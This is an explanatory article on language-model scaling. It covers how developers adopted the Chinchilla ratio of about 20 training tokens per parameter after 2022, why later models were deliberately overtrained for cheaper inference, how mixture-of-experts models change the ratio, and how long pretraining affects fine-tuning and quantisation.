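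Since that survey, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made inference much more expensive. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A better ratio of text to parameters improves a model by lowering its pretraining loss, so it could not have produced this kind of improvement.

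Later training still depends on what pretraining has produced. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that these later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Forethought notes that small models reach a much lower ceiling with this kind of training than large ones, although nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

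## How quickly did other developers adopt the new ratio?

Other developers could benefit from the Chinchilla correction only when they next trained a large model. The first openly documented model of about Chinchilla's size and training length was Meta's LLaMA-65B, released on 24 February 2023, about eleven months after DeepMind published its paper on 29 March 2022. Other developers published large models in between, but they had probably chosen the sizes of all these models before the paper came out. Developers who planned models afterwards mostly used the new ratio straight away, or came as close to it as their supply of text allowed.

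### Models before and after the paper

The table combines the developers' own figures with publication dates from a list of models that Epoch AI maintains.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training period | Size chosen before the Chinchilla paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | Before April 2022 | Yes |
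| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | About two months, winter 2021–22 | Yes |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | March to July 2022 | Yes |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI) | August 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 6 May to 3 July 2022 | Probably |
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | About 21 days | No |
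| Falcon-40B (Technology Innovation Institute) | March 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 25 | From December 2022 | No |
| BloombergGPT (Bloomberg) | March 2023 | 51 billion | 569 billion | 11 | About 53 days | No |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B (Cerebras) | April 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 20 | Unknown | No |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | Probably not |
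| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | After December 2022 | No |

The ratio rose from between 1 and 3 in the models of 2022 to around 20 in most of those of 2023.

A high ratio of training tokens to parameters is evidence of adoption only in a large model. Developers had been training models of every size on similar amounts of text, so their small models already had far more than 20 tokens per parameter. One of Meta's smaller OPT models, for example, has 1.3 billion parameters and about 230 training tokens for each. Google's UL2, with 20 billion parameters, had 50 tokens per parameter, but it appeared on 10 May 2022, only six weeks after DeepMind published its result. That was hardly long enough for Google to plan, train and write up a model in response.

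### Runs that were already under way

Google published PaLM about a week after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper. Although the two had the same parent company, the result seems to have come too late to affect PaLM, the largest model either was then preparing.

Meta wanted OPT-175B to be an open counterpart to GPT-3, so Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, copied GPT-3's size and planned to train on 300 billion tokens. Their corpus held only about 180 billion, so they trained on each piece of text 1.7 times on average. They published five weeks after DeepMind and acknowledged that models like theirs might be undertrained, suggesting that more training might still improve them.

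The GLM-130B team had a little more time to respond, because it began its final run on 6 May 2022. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites Hoffmann and colleagues as the reason for training on as many tokens as the team could. But the team chose 130 billion parameters because that was the most that would fit on a single server with eight 40-gigabyte chips. It had also spent months on trial runs at about this scale, more than 30 of which failed, so it had probably committed to the size before it saw Hoffmann and colleagues' paper.

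The GLM-130B team accepted DeepMind's result but could only partly follow it. The team had 768 chips for 60 days, enough to train the model on 400 billion tokens. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the best model for the same compute would have had about 53 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens.

### How BLOOM got its size

BigScience, an international research collaboration, had 18 weeks on a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM. After setting aside spare machines, it had 384 chips, or about 1.16 million chip-hours. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* that this would provide 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP after allowing a safety margin of roughly a tenth, about 23 percent more than GPT-3's budget.

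They fitted a curve to test runs on English text to find the best model size for this budget. They did not match the learning rate schedule to the length of each run, and their results closely reproduced Kaplan scaling. The curve gave an optimum of 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter.

The team treated those figures as an upper limit on the model's size and a lower limit on its training text. BLOOM had to work in 46 human languages, and training on the minimum would have left very little text for the rarer ones. Le Scao and colleagues therefore decided to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens, which left enough compute for 160 to 200 billion parameters. They then measured the training speed of 20 possible layouts and chose one with 176 billion parameters. To give the rarer languages more text, they had raised the ratio about fivefold before anyone on the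 project had seen DeepMind's result.

BigScience started training its BLOOM model on 11 March 2022, 18 days before the Chinchilla paper, and finished in early July. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the team had planned to train on its 341-billion-token dataset once, but added 25 billion tokens of repeated text when the revised scaling laws appeared during the run. Under the corrected formula, this would have lowered the loss by about 0.003 if repeated text were as useful as new text.

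A smaller model would have helped much more. By the same formula, a model with about 48 billion parameters, trained on about 890 billion tokens, would have matched BLOOM's loss with a third less compute. The formula describes mostly English text, so this is only a rough estimate for a multilingual model like BLOOM.

Le Scao and colleagues also calculated that Chinchilla scaling would have called for about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens at their budget. They thought this would have been difficult even if they had known about the result earlier, because their dataset had only about a third as many tokens and good multilingual text was scarce. BLOOM's low ratio was therefore due partly to timing and partly to a shortage of text that an earlier paper would not have solved.

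### The first models planned with the new rule

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) say that Chinchilla's scaling laws helped inspire their training method. Their largest model had slightly fewer parameters than Chinchilla and was trained on the same number of tokens, 1.4 trillion. But they disagreed with DeepMind about the best size for a model that many people will use, and trained their smaller models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio.

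LLaMA-65B was trained on as many tokens as Chinchilla and performed about as well. It did better on all but one of the common-sense benchmarks for which Touvron and colleagues had scores for both models, but it scored 63.4 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Chinchilla's 67.5. They suggested that the MMLU score was lower because their training data included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, whereas DeepMind had used up to two terabytes of books.

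Bloomberg, the financial information company, applied the rule most literally. Its researchers had a budget of 1.3 million chip-hours for *BloombergGPT* (2023), which they reduced by a quarter in their calculation because their memory-saving method repeats part of the computation. They then fitted straight lines to the best model sizes and token counts in DeepMind's paper and read off the values for their own budget. The envelope estimate gave 53 billion parameters and 1.11 trillion tokens, and the fixed-compute estimate gave 50 billion and 1.18 trillion.

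But Bloomberg had only about 700 billion tokens. It could have added more general text, but it wanted financial documents to make up at least half of the total. It chose 50 billion parameters, a size that let it train on all the text once and keep about 30 percent of the compute in reserve for failures and restarts. It stopped training after 569 billion tokens because the loss on held-out text was no longer improving.

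BloombergGPT was trained on slightly more text than its ratio of 11 tokens per parameter implies, because Bloomberg's tokenizer packs more text into each token than most do. A count on an earlier version of the dataset suggests that OPT's tokenizer would have produced about 18 percent more tokens, which would bring the ratio to about 13. Bloomberg's researchers noted that nobody knew how well DeepMind's rule carried over to a different tokenizer.

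Cerebras, a chip company, used the new ratio for a whole family of models, which meant training the smaller ones on less text than usual. Dey and colleagues at the company also tested the ratio on the dataset they used, the Pile, and found that about 20 tokens per parameter was the most efficient there too. They observed that earlier open models, including OPT and GPT-NeoX, were not designed to use compute efficiently.

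The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, used similar ratios even in preliminary experiments. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, trained their test models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 and 60 billion tokens, so that conditions would resemble those of the final runs. They describe Falcon-180B as the first publicly documented model of GPT-3's size to follow the revised rule. It appeared 17 months after DeepMind's paper and used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-3. A model this large with the new ratio took a long time to appear because a developer with only as much compute as GPT-3 used could follow the rule only by building a much smaller model.

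Google repeated the scaling study before it published PaLM 2 in May 2023, and also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The "PaLM 2 Technical Report" does not disclose the size of the largest model, but describes it as significantly smaller than PaLM and trained with more compute. It must therefore have been trained on more than PaLM's 780 billion tokens, at a ratio higher than PaLM's 1.4 tokens per parameter, but this is not enough information to calculate how close the ratio came to 20.

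Google had also continued training a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. In a comparison by Touvron and colleagues, the original scored 55.1 percent on MMLU and the longer-trained version scored 62.8 percent. Before it released PaLM 2, Google was evidently testing how much a model of about Chinchilla's size benefited from more text.

### Finding several times more text

Adopting the ratio required no new chips or new kind of network. Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA, a fairly conventional transformer, with a standard optimizer. They estimate that training took about 1.02 million A100 chip-hours for LLaMA-65B, compared with 0.81 million for OPT-175B and 1.08 million for BLOOM. The engineering was probably easier with smaller models, since Le Scao and colleagues describe models with more than 100 billion parameters as notoriously unstable to train.

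The new ratio mainly required more text. With the corrected constants, the best model for GPT-3's budget needs about a trillion training tokens, more than three times as many as OpenAI used. This was probably not a serious obstacle for Google, whose corpus for LaMDA was already large enough. It was a bigger problem for developers of open models. To train the best model for OPT-175B's budget, Meta would have had to train on its 180-billion-token corpus more than five times, and nobody knew how well a model would learn from so much repetition.

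Some people soon began to ask whether enough text existed. In *chinchilla's wild implications*, a widely read blog post from July 2022, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that data, rather than model size, now limited the performance of language models. Nostalgebraist also complained that published papers described their datasets too vaguely for anyone to tell whether developers were running out of general text.

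PaLM illustrates the first point, because Google would have gained more from extra training text than from extra parameters. With DeepMind's published constants, the shortage of text adds 0.19 to PaLM's predicted loss, and the model's limited size adds only 0.04. With the corrected constants, the figures are 0.09 and 0.04.

The shortage of English web text was mostly a shortage of processed data. About two thirds of LLaMA's training mix came from five snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots dated from 2017 to 2020, so the raw pages were available well before DeepMind published its result. Meta removed duplicate lines, non-English pages and low-quality text, and kept pages that resembled the sources cited in Wikipedia. With code, books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers added, the data came to about 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta used most of it only once,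 but used the books and Wikipedia a little more than twice.

Meta released the models and described how it had prepared the data. In April 2023, the company Together and its partners published RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the dataset with about 1.2 trillion tokens. The Falcon team filtered web pages and removed duplicates to build RefinedWeb, an English dataset of 5 trillion tokens, and released 600 billion of them. In Almazrouei and colleagues' small-scale tests, well-filtered web pages alone could do better than collections of carefully chosen sources such as books and academic papers. Many developers had believed that a good model needed such sources.

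In a little over a year, the text available for open models grew from hundreds of billions of tokens to trillions. Filtering web pages helped less for developers who needed a particular kind of text, such as Bloomberg, which needed financial documents, and BigScience, which needed text in rarer languages.

### What rival laboratories knew

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they have not published the figures. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor the amount of training text, and Anthropic has not disclosed these numbers for its Claude models. Almazrouei and colleagues complained in 2023 that the leading models were barely documented. OpenAI's later record of pretraining loss does not show when the company changed its practice.

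It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic found the error before DeepMind published it in March 2022. Both had people well placed to find it, since OpenAI had produced the 2020 scaling study and Kaplan later helped found Anthropic. It seems unlikely that either company ignored the paper when planning its next large models.

DeepMind does not appear to have published the dates of its experiments, but it must have known the new ratio for some time before publishing it, because it still had to train and test Chinchilla. Meta needed about three weeks on 2,048 chips to train LLaMA-65B, which took slightly less compute than Chinchilla. DeepMind used different hardware, but it probably had a lead of at least a month or two over outsiders, and the lead could have been much longer.

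### What took eleven months

Training took only a small part of the time between the Chinchilla paper and LLaMA-65B. Touvron and colleagues report using 2,048 chips for about five months to develop their models. The final runs for all four model sizes used about 1.77 million chip-hours, or about 36 days on 2,048 chips. The rest of the five months presumably went to experiments, failed runs and idle time.

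Meta must have started this work by late September 2022, five months before publication. Its Wikipedia text came from copies made between June and August of that year, so Meta cannot have finished the dataset much earlier. Roughly half of the eleven months had therefore passed before Meta was training at scale. Meta clearly spent some of this time preparing text, but it has not said how much it spent waiting for chips or deciding what to build after OPT.

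The Falcon team followed a similar timetable, beginning work on its software and data in August 2022 and starting training in December. Training Falcon-40B took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which its 384 chips could have completed in about seven weeks at half their maximum speed.

Most of the delay seems to have come from waiting and preparing for the next large training run. Developers showed little sign of doubting the result. Zhang and colleagues accepted within five weeks that their model might be undertrained, BigScience changed its plans during a run, and the GLM-130B team used the paper to decide how long to train. The four dense open models with more than 60 billion parameters in Epoch AI's list for 2023 all had between 19 and 42 tokens per parameter, so none went back to the ratios of 2022. This is a small sample, and the closed laboratories may have moved faster.

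## Why did developers go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter?

Chinchilla scaling minimises only the cost of training. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and a developer can partly make up for its size by training it on more text. If enough people use the model, the savings on running it exceed the extra cost of training. This is the main reason developers went past 20 tokens per parameter almost as soon as they had adopted that ratio. By early 2026, large open models typically had several hundred training tokens for each active parameter. Researchers call this overtraining, although the extra training is deliberate and usually still improves the model.

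### Adding inference to the calculation

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, extended DeepMind's calculation to cover a model's whole working life. Their total is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf,

where D is the number of training tokens and D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for its users, counting both their prompts and its answers. DeepMind had fixed the compute budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the parameters and training tokens that reach it with the lowest total.

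The total has no simple exact solution, so they solved it numerically, but the loss formula does show what the best model looks like. At the lowest total,

α × size penalty = (1 + D_inf/(3D)) × β × training penalty.

If nobody uses the model, the bracket equals 1 and the rule is the same as Chinchilla scaling. If users send it three times as many tokens as it was trained on, inference takes as much compute as training and the bracket equals 2. A smaller model trained on more text is then the better choice, with more of the loss coming from the model's limited size and less from limited training.

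Chinchilla itself makes a convenient example. With the corrected constants, its loss is 0.157 above E. Suppose DeepMind had wanted the same loss from a model half the size, with 35 billion parameters. The size penalty would be 482/(3.5 × 10¹⁰)^0.348, or about 0.104, which leaves 0.053 for the training penalty. Solving

2,085/D^0.366 = 0.053

gives about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 percent more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³. But each token the model processed for users would take 70 billion operations instead of 140 billion, so the smaller model would recover the extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

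The same calculation works for other sizes. Every model in the table has Chinchilla's predicted loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Less total compute than Chinchilla after | Best size for about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 | – | Very little use |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion served tokens | 2 trillion served tokens |
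| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 2.0 | 6.5 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 24 trillion | 360 trillion |

The first reductions in model size add little training compute because the curve of loss against model size is flat near its lowest point. Going from 70 to 50 billion parameters cuts the compute for each served token by 29 percent and adds only 6 percent to training compute. Further reductions require much more additional training compute. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, because its size penalty alone would exceed Chinchilla's total penalty of 0.157.

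A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would reach 2.5 trillion in about eight months. Sardana and colleagues noted in 2024 that demand for popular models could exceed billions of tokens per day, so a successful model could plausibly pass that point before its developer replaced it.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" concludes that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than Chinchilla scaling advises. In one of its examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text reduces the total compute for training and serving by 17 percent. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which uses 28 percent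 less compute.

These examples use DeepMind's published constants, which already favour smaller models. With those constants, the 35-billion-parameter model in the table would need only 2.4 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla and would take less compute even to train. With the corrected constants, the smaller model takes more compute to train, but the reason for choosing it remains.

Counting operations probably understates the advantage of a small model. In training, a chip typically runs at 40 to 60 percent of its maximum speed. Generating text is less efficient because the model produces one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that the chip then reaches only 1 percent of its maximum speed, so each operation takes about 50 times as much chip time as in training. On that assumption, a developer who expects only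 1.5 billion requests, or about 430 billion tokens, could match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with a 16-billion-parameter one and save 17 percent of the total cost. In the Chinchilla example, the break-even point would fall from 2.5 trillion tokens to about 50 billion generated tokens. Large services use their chips more efficiently by handling many requests together, so the real break-even point is probably between those two figures.

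The developer also has to choose the model's size before knowing how many people will use it. The extra training for a small model is wasted if nobody uses the model, but a large model that becomes popular is expensive to run for as long as it stays in service.

### Does a small model keep learning?

DeepMind fitted its formula mostly to models trained on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so the formula was not proof that training on thousands would work. According to one earlier proposal, a model below about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size could never match the performance of a compute-optimal one, however much text it was trained on.

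Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss was still falling at the end of the longest runs, and average scores on a broad set of benchmarks improved as it fell. Only the smallest size was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

When the researchers fitted DeepMind's formula to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much training on more text would help. Including the longer runs in the fit flattened the curves, but even then no single set of constants described the smallest model well. The bottom rows of the table above therefore probably underestimate the text needed. A 17.5-billion-parameter model might need considerably more than 29 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla, if it could do so at all.

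### From LLaMA to Llama 3

Meta made this argument before Sardana and colleagues quantified it. Its researchers cited the lower cost of running small models as an inspiration for the LLaMA series, and they trained the smallest LLaMA, with about 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. They trained later versions on far more. The table uses token counts from Epoch AI and from Sardana and colleagues. The last column divides each model's training compute by the minimum compute needed to reach the same loss under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

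| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to the least for that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 1.7 |
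| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.07 |

Within each generation, Meta trained every size on about the same amount of text, so the smallest model had by far the highest ratio of tokens to parameters. The largest stayed fairly close to the compute-optimal ratio and used little extra training compute. This makes sense if the largest model is meant to be as good as the budget allows and the smaller ones are meant for heavy use.

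Developers used extra training compute to get smaller models that take less compute to run. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with about 186 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens would have reached the same loss as Llama 3-70B with 42 percent less training compute. But it would have needed 2.7 times as many operations to process each token, so Llama 3-70B uses less compute overall after serving about 11 trillion tokens. The extra training compute for Llama 3-8B is much less certain, because its ratio of tokens to parameters is far outside the range of DeepMind's experiments.

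The exact ratios of small models may owe as much to convenience as to forecasts of demand. Collecting and filtering 15 trillion tokens is a large job, but once a developer has done it for the biggest model, training the others on the same text requires only more chip time. The clearest case is in the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of figures from developers' technical reports. Alibaba used a dataset of 36 trillion tokens for all its Qwen 3 models in 2025, or about 1,100 tokens per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Both ratios are unlikely to have come from estimates of how many people would use each model.

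### Which parameters should the ratio count?

The ratio of tokens to parameters in a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones, which are those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per total parameter, close to the Chinchilla figure of 20, but 400 per active parameter.

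Active parameters determine the compute for training and inference, so a developer allocating a compute budget has to use the ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter. But the parameters that are inactive for one token are used for others, and they increase how much the model can learn. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would have much less capacity than DeepSeek-V3. Treating 400 as twenty times the recommended amount of text therefore exaggerates how overtrained the model is. The ratio of 22 tokens per total parameter doesn't establish that the model is compute-optimal either, because the Chinchilla experiments used only dense models.

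Scaling experiments consistently show that mixture-of-experts models should train on more text per active parameter than dense models. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied the share of inactive experts at fixed compute budgets. As that share rose, loss fell steadily and the best total number of parameters grew, but the best number of active parameters shrank, so the same budget covered more text.

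In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) quantified the shift. They trained more than 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and fitted a formula whose constants depend on the number of experts.

| Compute (FLOP) | Experts | Best active parameters | Best training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 |
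| 10²⁰ | 8 | 990 million | 17 billion | 17 |
| 10²⁰ | 32 | 669 million | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10²² | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 |
| 10²² | 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8 |
| 10²² | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

Their ratio for dense models is only about 5, well below most other estimates, so the relative changes are more useful than the absolute numbers. Going from a dense model to 32 experts raises the best ratio about 6.5-fold at the smaller budget and 2.4-fold at the larger one. Neither increase is enough to raise 20 tokens per parameter to 400. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is loose, because that model is much bigger than any in these experiments and its experts are designed differently. Still, it suggests that the change of architecture explains part of DeepSeek-V3's high ratio and that some of the rest is ordinary overtraining.

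No fixed number has replaced 20 for mixture-of-experts models, partly because nobody has found a single best level of sparsity. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, finds that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number of parameters grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), by Sarkar, Tang and Zha at Amazon, reports the same trends as Abnar and colleagues in models with up to 79 billion total parameters. According to their formula, the sparsest model they had tested was the best choice at every compute budget.

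Hardware stopped them from going further. Very sparse models take up a lot of memory and spend more time passing data between chips, so the chips complete fewer useful operations per day. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that, on four servers running for five days, a less sparse model would end with a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one because it could complete more training in that time. The best number of tokens per active parameter therefore depends on the machines as well as the compute budget.

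Sparsity can also make a model worse in ways that the pretraining loss does not measure. In experiments by Abnar and colleagues, sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss. The researchers suspect this was because the sparser models used less computation per token. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones.

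### Ratios up to 2026

The number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models, which anyone can download, has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported this in August 2025 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, and added that recent models used about 20 times as much training data per parameter as Chinchilla scaling recommends.

Some of that growth comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models. Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months apart and trained on similar amounts of text, 15.6 and 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is ten times higher per active parameter but lower per total parameter. How parameters are counted doesn't explain all of the growth, though, because the ratio also rose among dense models with about 70 billion parameters, from 29 for Llama 2 in July 2023 to 248 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September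 2024.

The table continues the series to February 2026 with mixture-of-experts models, using figures from Epoch AI and the *synthetic pretraining tracker*.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX (Databricks) | 2024 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 91 | 333 |
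| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,636 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 65 | 719 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 2025 | 30 billion | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 833 | 7,143 |
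| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 31 | 953 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |

The largest models in the table were trained on 400 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Nemotron 3 Nano has a far higher ratio, as small models usually do. These examples do not clearly show whether the ratio is still rising 3.1-fold per year. Moonshot AI nearly doubled the ratio for its Kimi models between July 2025 and January 2026, but by training the existing Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Zhipu AI increased both active parameters and training tokens by about a quarter from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5, so its ratio hardly changed. Chinchilla scaling also recommends increasing parameters and tokens equally, but at a much lower ratio.

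### Many attempts at each question

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly improved answers by having a model reason at length or try the same problem many times. Both methods multiply the number of tokens used per request. In the calculation by Sardana and colleagues, this raises D_inf and so favours a smaller model with more training. Demand for tokens also seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

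Repeated attempts give small models a further advantage, because a model that costs less to run can make more attempts for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this to the loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where k is the number of attempts and G and γ are constants fitted to experiments. A task counts as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. They then fixed the amount of inference compute, C_inf, so that a model with N parameters gets C_inf/(2N) attempts. Halving the model's size doubles its attempts.

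The researchers fitted the formula to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. Most of these came from the study by Porian and colleagues, and the researchers trained 21 more at very high ratios of tokens to parameters. They also fitted a second formula that predicts accuracy directly. Under both formulas, the best model is much smaller and trained on far more text than under Chinchilla scaling.

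In a direct test, all the models had the same training compute of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and solved 49.9 percent of the problems. The best conventional model had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3 percent. By the 6ND rule, the small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21. The inference budget allowed the small model about 27 attempts and the larger one about two. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks, although on several of these both kinds of model solved at most a few percent of the problems.

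The comparison is somewhat uneven because, on five of the eight tasks, the conventional model had 901 million parameters, and this budget allowed only about five training tokens per parameter. More seriously, counting any correct attempt as a success assumes that something can recognise the correct one. A program can do this for code with tests or for a formal mathematical proof, but a user who receives 27 different answers to an ordinary question may be no better off.

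The result gives a good reason to overtrain models for work that software can check. How far it applies to large models is uncertain, because Roberts and colleagues extrapolate to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of their largest runs.

### Harder fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining so that it follows instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that very long pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from various points in its pretraining, using the same method each time. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of following instructions,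 and about 2 percent lower on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed at the level of a version with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues argue that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its parameters as pretraining goes on. In small models with 15 to 90 million parameters, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning changes the parameters too, so it can destroy more of what a heavily trained model has learned.

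The effect appeared in OLMo-1B, which was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, but not in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Most of the large models in the 2026 table are closer to 430, if active parameters are the right ones to count.

The amount of text may also be only part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which they argue leaves the model at a point where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. In four models with a billion parameters, they found that fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserved more of the original abilities than at a high one, even when both fitted the new data equally well. This explanation does not fully account for the small-scale experiments by Springer and colleagues,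 who lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and still found more damage after longer training.

Developers can reduce the damage from overtraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* suggests gentler fine-tuning, and *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes two other methods, mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data and moving gradually from pretraining text to fine-tuning data. Both methods reduced the damage while keeping strong results on the new task. Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, and found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell slightly but stayed far above 20.

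### Losses from compression

To save memory and time, developers often store a finished model's parameters less precisely, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16. This rounding, called quantisation, usually raises the loss a little. Quantisation and overtraining both reduce the cost of inference, so a developer will often want to use them together.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on more text makes rounding its parameters afterwards more damaging. The study trained 465 small models and then rounded their parameters. The damage grew roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter and increased sharply as the number of bits fell. At high enough ratios, the added damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text, so further pretraining made the rounded model worse. This may be because a model trained on more text stores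 more information in each parameter and so loses more when that parameter is rounded.

For most of this analysis, they used models with 30 to 220 million parameters. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied much larger open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and reached a different conclusion. The damage from rounding hardly changed while one of these models, SmolLM3, trained on about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. It rose sharply only when the learning rate came down at the end.

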